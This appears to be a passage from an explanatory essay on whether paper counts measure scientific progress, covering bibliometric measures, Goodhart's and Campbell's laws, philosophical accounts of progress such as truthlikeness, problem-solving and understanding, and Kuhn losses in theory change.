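# Measuring scientific progress by counting papers: proxy failure, research diversity and non-linear progress

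## How papers came to be counted

Universities, governments and funding bodies often judge scientific work by what they can count, most commonly published papers. They also judge individual researchers this way. In July 2018 India's University Grants Commission, which sets standards for the country's universities, issued new rules on who could become a professor. The first of two routes required a PhD, "published work of high quality", ten years' experience, a research score of 120 under criteria in an appendix, and at least ten papers in peer-reviewed journals or journals on the commission's own list. An associate professor needed seven papers and a score of 75. Hiring committees could debate what "high quality" meant, but the minimum number of papers was fixed, so a candidate for professor with nine papers did not qualify by that route, however good the papers were.

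The same rules also used numbers to judge foreign doctorates. A doctorate from a foreign university made its holder eligible for an assistant professorship if the university had ever ranked in the top 500 of one of three world rankings, as India's Ministry of Education explained in *Ph.D degree holder from a top foreign University/Institution eligible for recruitment* (2018). The commission has since drafted regulations to replace the 2018 rules, according to Careers360's *Draft UGC regulations lift cap on contract teacher hiring*.

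A count of ten papers describes a researcher's career. Whether it also indicates scientific progress depends on what progress is, how closely paper counts track it, and what researchers do once they know they will be judged on reaching ten.

### The common measures

The simplest measure is the output count: a number of research products, usually published papers, credited to a person, institution, field or country. The other common measures use citations, a citation being a reference in one paper to an earlier one. Fire and Guestrin (2018), in *Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics*, treat the following as the long-standing yardsticks of academic success, alongside the output count:

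- Citation count: how many times later papers refer to a given paper, or to everything a given person has written.
- Journal impact factor: the average number of citations in one year to the articles that a journal published in the two years before.
- h-index: the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each.

If a journal publishes 200 articles over two years and those articles receive 600 citations in the third year, its impact factor is 3. This is an average for the journal, and any one of the articles may have no citations.

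A researcher's h-index is the largest number h for which h of their papers have at least h citations each. Suppose one researcher has five papers, with 25, 8, 5, 3 and 3 citations. All five have at least three citations, but only three have four or more, so the h-index is 3. A second researcher, with four papers cited four times each, has a higher h-index of 4, despite having only 16 citations in total to the first researcher's 44. If the first researcher's best paper had drawn 2,500 citations instead of 25, the h-index would still be 3. According to Hobma, in *Evaluative Measures or Game-Able Targets?*, the measure is meant to favour people who consistently publish well-cited work over people with one enormous success. The number of papers still matters, because a researcher's h-index cannot exceed it.

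### From catalogues to growth curves

*The catalogue that made metrics and changed science* (2017), by the historian Alex Csiszar, traces the idea of ranking scientists by their papers to 1830. Charles Babbage, the computing pioneer, was exasperated at how little recognition science got in England, and suggested that how much scientists had published might help to identify the eminent. Almost nobody agreed. Scientists of that period, such as Charles Darwin and the geologist Charles Lyell, made their names with books, and papers in periodicals seemed a distraction from the real work. In the late 1860s, the Royal Society of London began to publish its *Catalogue of Scientific Papers*, which was supposed to list every paper in a scientific periodical since 1800. The catalogue was arranged by author, which made each scientist's papers easy to count. By the end of the century, scientists and onlookers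 were comparing totals, and within a few more decades academics had come to fear the rule of "publish or perish".

Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, applied the same arithmetic to science as a whole. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963, quoted in Pendlebury's *Science's Go-Go Growth*), he observed that the size of science, measured by its journals, "tends to double within a period of 10 to 15 years", and had done so since the early eighteenth century. According to Bornmann and Mutz's *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), the evidence for exponential growth came from the papers in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* and the references listed in the 1961 edition of the Science Citation Index.

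That index was itself new, founded in the 1960s by Eugene Garfield, who also devised the impact factor. A citation index lets a reader start from a paper and find everything later that cites it, whereas a bibliography leads only to the older work the paper uses. The index therefore made citations about as easy to count as papers.

Price (1965), in *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*, put the growth of the literature since Newton's day at a little under a million-fold in nearly 300 years. This roughly matches a doubling every fifteen years, since twenty doublings multiply the literature by 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million. Price also proposed a mechanism in which the average paper receives about one citation a year for as long as it exists, and writing a new one takes about twelve references. Each existing paper therefore "produces" a twelfth of a new one every year, and the literature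 grows by about 8% annually, which would double it in nine years, slightly faster than the observed range. The mechanism explains less than it seems to, because every citation that one paper receives is a reference given by another, so the growth rate, the citations received per paper and the references given per paper have to agree whatever is driving the growth.

Price did not expect this growth to last. If it continued at the old rate for another century or so, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population". By the 1965 paper, Price thought that the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling behind the old curve since about 1950, and that free growth there would end within 30 to 45 years of that date. But developing countries might keep the world total doubling at its usual pace.

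Later counts partly support this. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020) fitted growth curves jointly to four large publication databases, going back to the beginnings of modern science. They found that the cumulative number of publications grew by 4.10% a year overall, doubling every 17.3 years. This growth is still exponential, but slower than Price's estimate of a doubling every 10 to 15 years, which corresponds to about 4.7% to 7.2% a year. However, no single rate fits the whole record well. The best-fitting model had five periods, each with its own growth rate, and the researchers could match the periods to events such as industrialization and the Second World War.

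The best recent figures for papers per year come from *Discovery* (2026), published by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. It counts 3.5 million science and engineering articles worldwide in 2024, up about 60% from 2.2 million in 2014. China and India account for roughly two-thirds of the increase. American output rose by under 3% over the decade and Japanese output fell, which is close to the pattern Price had guessed, at least for these years.

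All of these totals depend on the definition of a paper. NCSES counts papers from peer-reviewed journals and selected conference proceedings in Scopus, a database owned by the publisher Elsevier. Fire and Guestrin, using Microsoft's much broader database, report over 7 million papers for 2014, more than three times the NCSES figure for that year. Microsoft's database includes news items, comments and response letters. When Fire and Guestrin kept only items with a digital identifier and at least five references, the number of records fell from about 120 million to about 22 million.

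### Why administrators wanted numbers

Price counted papers to study science. In their foreword to his *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, the sociologist Robert Merton and Garfield judge that the methods of the original book proved more consequential than its provisional findings. Managers adopted these methods late in the twentieth century. Hobma gives two reasons: there was by then too much literature for anyone to survey without indexes and rankings, and governments, which were spending more public money on research and expecting more from it, wanted proof of output. Publication and citation rates became important in job applications. Journals competed on impact factor, and universities competed on prizes and numbers of highly cited researchers.

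Funding also depended on scores, although the scores were not always counts. Britain began to assess its universities' research in 1986. By the 1990s, according to the London Review of Books, each department received a grade from 1 to 5*, the results appeared as league tables, and research funding depended on the grades. Panels of academics set the grades by judgement, but the British system, like the Indian rule, attached consequences to a short published score.

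Counting papers is appealing partly because it is quick. A clerk with access to a database can do it in minutes, while an expert needs days to read ten papers properly. Counts also let a dean compare two candidates without understanding either one's specialty, though comparisons across fields are much less reliable because some fields publish and cite far more than others. Finally, counting provides some check on favouritism. If the committee must apply a fixed threshold, it has to reject a well-connected applicant with too few papers, and an outsider with twelve can point to them. This matters to anyone who has seen appointments go to a professor's protégés.

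Measures that are convenient to collect lose some meaning. High Pay Centre's *Kittens are evil* reports an argument by Lowe, a critic of target-setting, that information about outcomes can be "simple, comparable and efficient to collect" or it can give a meaningful picture, but never both. Lowe was discussing social policy, and the choice is probably less stark. A paper count does carry some information. Price thought that prolific authors tended to produce more of the important work, but he warned that the correlation between the number of an author's papers and their importance was by no means perfect.

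### Proxies, targets and the laws about them

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something valued but hard to measure. *Lessons Learned from the History of Social Indicators* similarly defines a social indicator as a set of statistics that stands in for what nobody can measure directly. A target is a measure on which rewards such as jobs, grants or funding depend. The output count is only a proxy for research activity when statisticians tabulate it, but the Indian rule also made it a target. Statisticians cannot fully separate the two uses, because national totals include papers that people wrote to meet targets. NCSES warns that raw counts can mislead partly because countries differ in how they reward researchers for publishing.

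The best-known warning about targets came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks could not control inflation directly, so they set targets for the quantity of money. Of the several ways to define that quantity, each bank chose the one that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. That year Charles Goodhart, a British economist, told a conference in Sydney that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. In an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls this as a humorous throwaway line based on only limited observation. He had been struck that the breakdowns were worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets, although the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 might have upset any measure.

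Goodhart's explanation is that people change their behaviour when a target gives them a reason to, and that authorities who want to claim success may ignore this. Selection could also explain part of the pattern. A bank that picks the series that has tracked income best is picking partly on luck, so the series will tend to track income less closely afterwards even if nobody changes their behaviour.

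Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how governments evaluate social programmes, had been making a related point since 1969. He argued, in what is now known as Campbell's law, that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to monitor. In one of his examples, some American police departments came under pressure over their clearance rates, the share of crimes they solved. Officers could inflate the rate by not recording complaints until they had solved them. They could also raise it by offering a captured burglar a lighter sentence for confessing to other unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some the burglar had not committed, which undermined justice. Campbell took the evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal.

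The familiar wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from *'Improving ratings'*, an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (1997) on the audit of British universities. Strathern built on a version by the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin and had examinations in mind. The more everyone expects students to get an upper-second-class degree, the less that degree distinguishes one student from another.

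These statements are often grouped together as Goodhart's law, which here means the claim that a measure loses its value as a measure once it becomes a target. But they differ in ways that matter for science. Goodhart said that regularities "tend" to collapse, while Strathern dropped the hedge, and only Campbell's law includes damage to the activity being measured. If paper counts changed which research people did, and how carefully they did it, the loss would be much larger than if hiring committees only lost a convenient way to tell good researchers from bad ones. None of the three measured how often such failures happen or how bad they get, so finding out how far the laws hold for scientific papers requires looking at the record of what researchers did.

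### Three questions about progress

Arguments about whether scientific progress has sped up or slowed down often mix separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) distinguishes three: what progress in science is, how anyone can recognise it, and how much of it there has been.

The first question is about standards. Calling a change progress means saying that things got better in some respect, and someone has to specify that respect. An increase in papers is only a change. The second question is about indicators, meaning evidence that progress has occurred, as distinct from what progress consists in. Paper counts might be decent evidence under some conditions and poor evidence under others. Goodhart's law belongs here because it is a claim about when an indicator stops working. The third question is one of fact. The second half of Campbell's law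 bears on it too, because a distorted activity may achieve less. But nobody can settle the third question without some answer to the other two. Reading the 60% rise in articles between 2014 and 2024 as a 60% rise in the pace of progress assumes that papers are what progress consists in, or a reliable sign of it, and that a paper in 2024 was worth as much as one in 2014.

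## What scientific progress is, and why a paper count does not define it

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about what progress is, but none of their main accounts gives any role to the number of papers. The criteria they propose instead help explain why.

The debate about scientific progress is about cognitive progress, which means improvement in what science knows, understands or can solve. A discipline can also improve by getting more money, training its students better or building better instruments, and these changes often lead to cognitive progress. In *Understanding scientific progress*, Dellsén (2021) says that a change constitutes progress if it is an improvement whatever happens afterwards, and promotes progress if its value lies in causing later improvements or making them more likely. A research grant promotes progress, but it is less obvious whether a published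 paper constitutes progress or only promotes it.

Dellsén's survey *Scientific Progress: Four Accounts* (2018) opens with the history of atomic theory, which shows why scientific progress is hard to define. John Dalton took atoms to be indivisible. J.J. Thomson concluded that they contain electrons, spread through a positively charged substance. Ernest Rutherford moved the positive charge into a small nucleus, Niels Bohr put the electrons on fixed orbits, and Erwin Schrödinger replaced Bohr's model with a fully quantum-mechanical one. Almost everyone would call each step an improvement. But the first four theories are, strictly speaking, false, and Schrödinger's may turn out to be false too, which makes it hard to explain these improvements as discoveries of truths. An account of progress therefore has to explain how scientists can improve on one false theory by adopting another.

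### Getting closer to the truth

Karl Popper argued that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. This closeness, called truthlikeness, has to depend on how much a theory says as well as how accurate it is. Someone who cared only about avoiding error would stick to statements like "it will rain or it won't", which are certain to be true but useless.

Popper proposed that a new theory is closer to the truth than an old one if it keeps all the old theory's true consequences, adds no false ones, and either gains a true consequence or loses a false one. In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller showed that this definition can never rank one false theory above another. Suppose the new theory is false but implies some truth that the old one did not. Because it is false, it also implies some falsehood, so it implies the statement that combines the two. That statement is false, and the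 old theory did not imply it, because it did not imply the truth it contains. The new theory has therefore gained a false consequence. A similar argument shows that a false theory cannot lose a false consequence without losing a true one. The definition therefore cannot rank Dalton's and Thomson's theories, although it was meant for such cases.

Ilkka Niiniluoto, the Finnish philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on progress, developed a replacement based on similarity. Start with a question and a list of complete answers, exactly one of them true. Measure how far each answer lies from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A theory allows some of the answers and excludes the rest, and its truthlikeness is

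Tr = 1 − (a × D_min + b × D_sum)

where D_min is the distance from the truth to the nearest answer the theory allows, D_sum is the total distance of all the answers it allows (as a share of the total for the whole list), and a and b are weights. On the truthlikeness account, science makes progress precisely when scientists replace a theory with one that has a higher Tr.

A true finding can leave a field further from the truth than ignorance would if the field already holds a false theory, which matters for anyone who wants to count papers. Niiniluoto shows this with an example in which the true number of planets is 8 and the possible answers run from 0 to 20. Astronomers hold the false theory that there are 9 or 20 planets. On his measure of closeness to the truth, with parameters a = 0.5 and b = 0.25, this theory scores about 0.95 because 9 is so close to 8. They then learn, correctly, that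 there are 8 or 20 planets. Combining the two leaves only 20, which scores 0.67. An astronomer with no idea, who allowed every number, would score 0.75.

The best argument for this account is that it can rank false theories, which is necessary to explain progress in the history of the atom. It also explains how scientists can be wrong about whether they are making progress. Calculating Tr requires knowing the true answer, so scientists have to estimate it. They work out the score the theory would have if each possible answer were true, then average these scores, weighting each by how probable that answer is given the evidence. A new theory can therefore have a higher estimated score than the old one but a lower real score.

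In the hard case, the number of mistakes in a prediction depends on the words used to describe it. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Ann predicted cold, rainy and windy, which is one mistake. Bob predicted cold, dry and still, which is three. Now suppose we replace "rainy" and "windy" with two invented words. Weather is "matched" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "paired" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. In these words, the actual weather is hot, matched and paired. The predictions are the same as before, but Ann's is now described as cold, unmatched and unpaired, which is three mistakes, and Bob's as cold, matched and paired, which is one.

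Miller argued forcefully for this kind of objection. Niiniluoto replies that we can compare theories only as rival answers to the same question, and only after translating them into a common vocabulary. That answers the weather example, where the new words are plainly contrived. It helps less when scientists disagree about which vocabulary to use, as they often do when a field changes its basic concepts.

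### Solving problems

Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), thought nobody could compare the truth of theories across such changes. Kuhn and, later, Larry Laudan instead defined progress in terms of solving problems. Laudan wrote that "science progresses just in case successive theories solve more problems than their predecessors" (quoted in Shan, 2022, *The Functional Approach*).

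Laudan scores a theory by adding up the empirical problems it solves and subtracting its anomalies and conceptual problems, all weighted by importance. An empirical problem is anything about the natural world that needs explaining, such as why hydrogen emits light only at certain wavelengths, which Bohr's theory could explain and Rutherford's could not. An anomaly is a problem that the theory fails to solve but some rival solves. A conceptual problem is a contradiction inside the theory, or a clash with other theories or methods that scientists accept. In *A New Functional Approach to Scientific Progress*, Shan compares a theory that has 50 significant solved problems and 10 significant anomalies and conceptual problems with a theory for which the numbers are reversed. If every problem has a weight of one, the scores are 40 and −40.

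An advantage of this account is that scientists can apply it. In *The Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan (1981) argues that it is irrational to pursue a goal if we don't know how to achieve it, couldn't recognise it if we got there, and can't tell whether we are getting closer. He thinks truth is such a goal, but that solving a problem is not. A theory solves a problem when it entails, together with the starting conditions, a description of the facts that needed explaining, and anyone can check an entailment. Scientists still agree that Ptolemy's astronomy explained why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, even though it was false. Niiniluoto replies that Laudan asks too much, because it can be rational to pursue a goal when there are reasonable indicators of getting closer to it, even without a mechanical test.

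Counting solved problems is difficult. Newton's mechanics gives the orbit of Mars, which could count as one solved problem. Given a starting position, it also gives the position of Mars at every later moment, which could count as infinitely many. Laudan replied that a theory only gets credit for states of affairs that someone has already observed, which are always finite in number. This makes the count finite, but it is still arbitrary. If an astronomer records Mars every night, Newton's theory gets credit for about 365 solved problems a year, but if the astronomer records it weekly, the theory gets credit for 52. Laudan conceded that the approach still needed clear criteria for telling problems apart and for weighing them.

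The weights are also a problem. According to *Laudan's Problem Solving Model*, chemists between 1840 and 1885 preferred Liebig's theory of acids to Lavoisier's, although Liebig's had three major conceptual problems and Lavoisier's had one. A defender of Laudan could say that Lavoisier's single problem was worse than Liebig's three, or that Liebig's theory solved enough empirical problems to compensate. Because nobody has fixed the weights in advance, both replies are possible but neither is very convincing.

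The philosopher Alexander Bird raises the more basic objection that Laudan's account can count a false theory as progress. Nicole Oresme, a fourteenth-century scholar, believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. Suppose he had adopted a theory that explained why. By the standards of the time, the theory would have solved a problem, so on Laudan's account it would have been progress, even though goat's blood does nothing to diamonds and there was nothing to explain. If scholars then derived more solutions from the same theory, those would count as further progress. Bird adds that if they later replaced it with a true theory that had not yet solved as many problems, Laudan would have to call the change a step backwards. In *In Praise of Truth and Substantive Rationality*, Koertge describes Laudan's scoring as adding points for solved problems and subtracting points for the rest, and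 complains that it makes every crank a success.

Laudan regarded the lack of a truth requirement as a strength. Realists take theories to be attempts to describe the world, including the parts nobody can observe. They can agree that science is about solving problems but require a solution to be true or close to it. Oresme's explanation of how goat's blood splits diamonds would then not count as progress. With truth back in the definition, scientists can no longer be certain which problems they have solved. That drawback seems worth accepting, since the alternative is to count explanations like Oresme's as progress.

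### Accumulating knowledge

In *What is Scientific Progress?*, Bird (2007) argues that scientific progress is precisely the accumulation of scientific knowledge. On the usual view, a person knows something only if they believe it, it is true, and the belief is adequately justified. For Bird, then, a change that adds true beliefs without justification is not progress, even if it brings the field closer to the truth.

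The main argument for this concerns René Blondlot, a French scientist whose unreliable, subjective observations led him to believe in a kind of radiation he called N-rays. N-rays do not exist. If something fitting his description did exist, his belief would have been true by luck, and Bird thinks it would clearly be wrong to call this progress.

The intuition is fairly common, but its force is debatable. Rowbottom (2023) points out in *Scientific Progress* that Blondlot also held many false beliefs about the supposed evidence, so someone who cares only about truth could still judge that the episode made things worse overall. Rowbottom also suggests that justification matters because it leads to the truth. On that view, Blondlot's methods were bad because they would usually produce error, and we hesitate to praise the one time they didn't.

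False theories are a bigger problem for Bird's account than for Niiniluoto's, because nobody can know something false. Bird responds by looking for weaker claims that the theories got right. If Newton's theory is approximately true, then "approximately Newton's theory" is true, and physicists could know that. Niiniluoto objects that scientists usually put their theories forward as exact, without knowing how large a margin of error would make them true. Astronomers also rejected Ptolemy's system rather than keeping it in the form "approximately Ptolemy".

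In *Scientific Progress and Modern Cosmology*, Dürr and Dellsén argue that cosmology as a whole has this problem. In 1932 Albert Einstein and Willem de Sitter proposed a model of the expanding universe that set the curvature of space and the cosmological constant, a term in Einstein's equations, to zero. They had little evidence for either choice, and said that better data might show space to be curved. Cosmologists still used the model as one of their standards for much of the century, partly because it gave observers something to measure. Cosmology has clearly progressed since then, but for long stretches it is hard to say what cosmologists knew. Bird could reply that models like this one led to later progress but were not progress themselves. That is a fair answer for some episodes, but it becomes less plausible the more of cosmology's history it has to cover.

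### Enabling understanding

Dellsén's alternative is known as the noetic account, from a Greek word for understanding. In the version given by Dellsén, in *The Noetic Approach*, science makes progress on a phenomenon if and only if the scientific information open to the public changes in a way that lets the people with a use for it, scientists or not, understand that phenomenon better. The more their understanding can improve as a result, the greater the progress. To understand something is to grasp a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of what it depends on and what it does not. Christiaan Huygens's law of the pendulum is a compact example. The time T for one full swing is approximately

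T ≈ 2π√(L/g)

where L is the pendulum's length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Someone who grasps this can work out what would happen if the pendulum were four times as long (each swing would take twice as long), and can also see that a heavier weight would make no difference.

The argument for the account rests on cases where understanding does not increase together with knowledge or truthlikeness. In 1905 Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, using a theory of heat that was still highly speculative. On Dellsén's view, Einstein did not yet have the justification that knowledge requires, but the explanation was still progress. A fact can also be known without adding to understanding. Between 2000 and 2009, margarine consumption in the United States and the divorce rate in Maine had a correlation of 0.99. Anyone can look this up, but it doesn't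 help anyone understand margarine or divorce, since neither depends on the other or, presumably, on any common cause. Even if a journal published a thousand accurate correlations like this one, Dellsén would not count them as progress.

Bird replies that some work seems to be progress before anyone understands what it found, such as the discovery of X-rays in 1895 or the cataloguing of stars. Dellsén answers that collecting data promotes progress rather than constituting it, and that an activity that promotes a lot of progress can be worth more than one that constitutes a little. The X-ray case is less clear than Bird suggests, because Wilhelm Röntgen's first report already described how well the rays passed through different materials, which is information about what depends on what. A star catalogue is a better example for Bird, because many astronomers would consider a good one to be progress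 in itself and not only a means to it.

Of the four accounts, Dellsén's ties progress most closely to publication. On this account, science does not progress when a company makes a discovery and keeps it secret, even if the company's own researchers understand more than before. Journal articles are Dellsén's standard example of public information. But publication matters here because of what readers can learn from the article, so a published paper from which nobody could learn anything new does not add to progress.

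Two other accounts put more emphasis on what scientists can do. For Shan, science progresses if and only if scientists propose more useful exemplary practices. An exemplary practice is a way of defining and solving problems. It is useful if others can repeat it and if it gives them a reliable framework for solving further problems and finding new ones across different fields. Shan's main example is Gregor Mendel's work on peas. Biologists largely overlooked it until 1900, so Shan drops Kuhn and Laudan's assumption that scientists can tell when they are making progress. Dellsén objects that physicists made progress throughout the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries by applying Newton's mechanics to one phenomenon after another, without any new practice. The philosopher Heather Douglas defines progress as an increased capacity to predict, control, manipulate and intervene. This definition suits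 medicine well, but Niiniluoto worries that it turns scientific progress into technological progress. It also seems to undervalue discoveries like the detection of gravitational waves, which has so far added little to anyone's ability to control things.

### "More papers is more progress"

Philosophers do not defend paper counting as an account of progress, but people who use publication totals to measure the pace of science rely on something like it. As a rival to the other accounts, it would be the view that science progresses precisely when scientists publish papers, and that it progresses more when they publish more. Its one advantage is that anyone with a database can apply it, so it meets Laudan's demand for a recognisable goal better than his own account does.

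Defining scientific progress by the number of papers gives strange results. The total never falls except when publishers withdraw papers, so science could hardly ever go backwards, and it would advance in any year when anyone published anything. Mendel's 1866 paper on peas would count as much as the least interesting paper published that year.

Polywater was a supposed form of water in which the molecules had joined into long chains. Scientists now think that the samples contained something else, and the usual explanation is contamination with sweat. Rowbottom describes the hundreds of papers on polywater in the 1970s as an apparent "step backwards". If progress were measured by counting papers, each of them would add to it, and each paper showing that polywater did not exist would add the same amount. On Laudan's account, some polywater researchers might have made progress, since they may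 have solved problems by the standards of their field at the time. But they would get credit for the solutions, regardless of how many papers they published.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Niiniluoto gives a general reason why counts fail as definitions. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Whether a work contributes to progress, and how much, depends on its content and on what the scientific community already knew when it came out.
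2. A paper count ignores both, because every paper adds one.
3. So two sets of papers can have the same count and contribute different amounts to progress.
4. If a quantity can stay the same while the amount of progress differs, it does not define progress.
5. Therefore a paper count does not define progress.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the paper count as a definition of progress has to reject a premise. The only one they could plausibly reject is the claim about content and prior knowledge, and even that would be hard. If a journal reprints an old article under a new title, the count goes up by one but nobody learns anything. Publishing a result that would have been a major discovery in 1900 but is now a homework exercise would also contribute nothing, even though its content has not changed.

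Repeating an experiment can be valuable even when the result is the same. On Bird's account, a successful repetition might supply the justification that turns a belief into knowledge. How much a repetition adds depends on how well established the result already was, and the tenth usually adds less than the first. Replication therefore supports the premise, though it might look like a counterexample.

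Weighting each paper by how much it contributes would also work if the weights were right, but someone would have to read each paper and compare it with what was known before to set them. After that, the number of papers would add no information. Weighting papers by citations avoids the reading, but a citation count, like a paper count, does not measure content.

### When a count could still be a good indicator

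A paper count can still be good evidence of progress, just as a falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm without being the storm itself. Niiniluoto's argument is about what progress is, so somebody who uses counts as an indicator can accept all of it.

Suppose that contributions to progress can be measured on a single scale. The total progress in a period is then the number of papers multiplied by the average contribution per paper. The paper count tracks this total only if the average stays about the same, or changes in a known way that we can correct for. If scientists publish 60% more papers and the average contribution falls by 37.5%, the total does not change (1.6 × 0.625 = 1). Comparing two countries or two fields also requires their averages to be similar, which is a strong assumption for fields such as mathematics and medicine.

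The average must also account for overlap between papers. Ten teams that publish the same finding in the same month contribute less than ten teams with different findings, even if each paper looks equally good on its own. Sample size also matters. Across a country's hundreds of thousands of papers, the proportions of brilliant and worthless work may stay roughly the same from year to year. But if a candidate for a professorship has ten papers, one could easily be worth more than the other nine together. So the count is probably least reliable for judging individuals, which is one of its most common uses.

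Finally, the relationship between paper counts and progress has to hold even when people know about it. A barometer is reliable partly because its reading does not affect the weather. Researchers, however, have a reason to raise their paper counts if their jobs depend on them, which was Goodhart's point about targets.

Checking whether these conditions hold requires a way of assessing contributions that does not use the count. Niiniluoto concludes that research assessments can use indicators as tools but must ultimately rely on the judgement of people who know the field. This is right at least for checking the indicator. If experts had shown that paper counts agreed well with their judgements in some field, an administrator might reasonably use the counts there for a while without asking the experts every time.

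### Activity, quality, impact and progress

Paper counts are best at measuring activity, meaning how much research people are doing and reporting. The inferences from activity to quality, from quality to impact, and from impact to progress can each fail, though they are easy to make.

Quality is how well researchers do their work. A skilled team can run an excellent study and find nothing important, and a careless team can find something important by luck. Niiniluoto still thinks skilful work makes progress highly probable, and that the best practical way to promote it is therefore to fund good research. But a paper count reflects quality only indirectly, through whatever standards journals apply.

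Impact is the actual influence that research has on other research at a given time. In 1983 Ben Martin and John Irvine, who studied research policy, suggested linking scientific progress to impact. Their suggestion has some merit. A discovery that nobody hears about does not change what the scientific community believes, and Niiniluoto agrees that nobody can advance scientific knowledge without affecting those beliefs. Impact is also easier to observe than truth, because other papers cite the influential ones.

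Niiniluoto replies that influence can move a field in the wrong direction. The first reports of polywater had a large impact, since other scientists wrote hundreds of papers about it. If impact were progress, those reports would rank among the more progressive work of their time.

Mendel's paper casts doubt on the other half of the proposal, that progress requires impact. If it does, Mendel contributed almost nothing until biologists took up his work in 1900. On Dellsén's account, he contributed when he published in 1866, because the information was then available to anyone who looked. It is not clear which view is right, and the answer may depend on whether we are asking what Mendel achieved or what biologists had learned. Either way, a measure of impact taken in 1890 would have missed one of the most important papers of the century.

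### Rescher's square root

In 1978 the philosopher Nicholas Rescher proposed that the number of important papers is the square root of the total, a rule he called "Rousseau's law". Under this rule, 10,000 papers include 100 important ones, and 40,000 include 200. Four times as many papers bring only twice as many important ones, so the important share falls from 1% to 0.5%.

Under this rule, growth in output greatly exaggerates growth in important work. The number of science and engineering articles published worldwide rose from 2.2 million in 2014 to 3.5 million in 2024, but the number of important articles would have risen only from about 1,480 a year to about 1,870, or 26%. The count would still be a usable indicator, because more papers would always mean more important papers, and taking the square root would give the size of the increase.

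The rule is disputed, however. Niiniluoto calls it only an alleged statistical regularity, and its results depend on how papers are grouped. If two fields publish 10,000 papers each, the rule gives 100 important papers per field, or 200 in total, but only about 141 if the two are treated as one field. It therefore cannot hold both for the separate fields and for the two combined. Similarly, ten years with 10,000 papers each give 1,000 important papers if each year is treated separately, but about 316 if the decade is treated as a whole. Anyone who uses the rule has to say which grouping it applies to and why, and needs a way to recognise important papers to test it.

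## Four senses in which progress is not linear

Rescher's rule changes how papers convert into progress, but it still puts progress on a single scale. Historians and philosophers who call scientific progress non-linear usually doubt that it belongs on one. They may mean any of four things:

- Progress is not purely cumulative. When scientists adopt a better theory, they sometimes lose an explanation that the old one gave them.
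- Progress is uneven in time. A field can stall or go backwards for decades and then advance quickly.
- Progress branches. Two theories can each improve on their predecessor without either being better than the other.
- Progress has no fixed destination. Scientists can improve on what they have without approaching one final account of nature.

A person can hold one of these views without the others. Someone might think, for example, that scientific knowledge is never lost but grows in bursts. Evidence for one view is therefore not automatically evidence for the others.

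### What scientists lose when theories change

In 1936 George Sarton, a founder of the history of science as a discipline, wrote that acquiring and organising positive knowledge were "the only human activities which are truly cumulative and progressive" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). John Stuart Mill had expressed the same idea in 1831, when he wrote that the physical sciences were "continually growing, but never changing" (quoted in Daston 2016, *When Science Went Modern*). On this view, each generation adds to scientific knowledge without ever needing to replace its foundations, above all Newton's mechanics.

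Kuhn thought scientific knowledge grows steadily only some of the time. In ordinary periods, researchers in a field share a paradigm, meaning the theories, methods and model solutions that guide their work. They solve puzzles within the paradigm, which Kuhn called normal science. Knowledge grows steadily in these periods because new work builds directly on earlier work, as *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* explains. But some problems resist every attempt to solve them. If these anomalies become serious enough, researchers may abandon the paradigm for another one, a change Kuhn called a revolution. Secord, in *Against revolutions*, points out that Kuhn's revolutions were frequent and could take place among a hundred specialists or fewer, although many readers thought he meant a handful of world-changing events.

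After a scientific revolution, the new theory may dismiss or leave unsolved some problems that the old one solved. These problems are called Kuhn losses. Kuhn expected a new paradigm to keep "a relatively large part" of the old one's problem-solving ability, so he still thought revolutions were progress overall.

René Descartes, for example, could explain why the planets all go around the Sun in the same direction. In 1644 he proposed that the Sun lies at the centre of a vast vortex of invisible matter, which carries the planets around. Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day* compares them to leaves in a whirlpool. Everything in a whirlpool turns the same way, so the planets would too.

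In his *Principia* (1687), Newton argued that Descartes's vortices could not produce the motions astronomers observed. Under Kepler's third law, the length of a planet's year grows with its distance from the Sun raised to the power 1.5. Newton calculated that in a fluid swirling around a spinning sphere, the time for one circuit would instead grow with the square of the distance. Jupiter is about 5.2 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so Kepler's law correctly gives it a year of 5.2^1.5, or about 11.9 Earth years, while Newton's vortex gives 5.2², or about 27. Comets were also a problem for Descartes, because they cut across the planets' paths and some travel the opposite way. Even so, the nineteenth-century historian William Whewell found that French mathematicians were still using Descartes's language almost half a century after the *Principia*.

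Newton's theory explained far more than Descartes's, but it did not explain why the planets all orbit the Sun in the same direction. The Sun pulls on a planet equally hard whichever way the planet is going, so a solar system with half its planets going backwards would obey Newton's laws just as well. Newton attributed the arrangement to God. Physicists who adopted his theory could calculate orbits accurately, but they lost Descartes's physical explanation of the shared direction.

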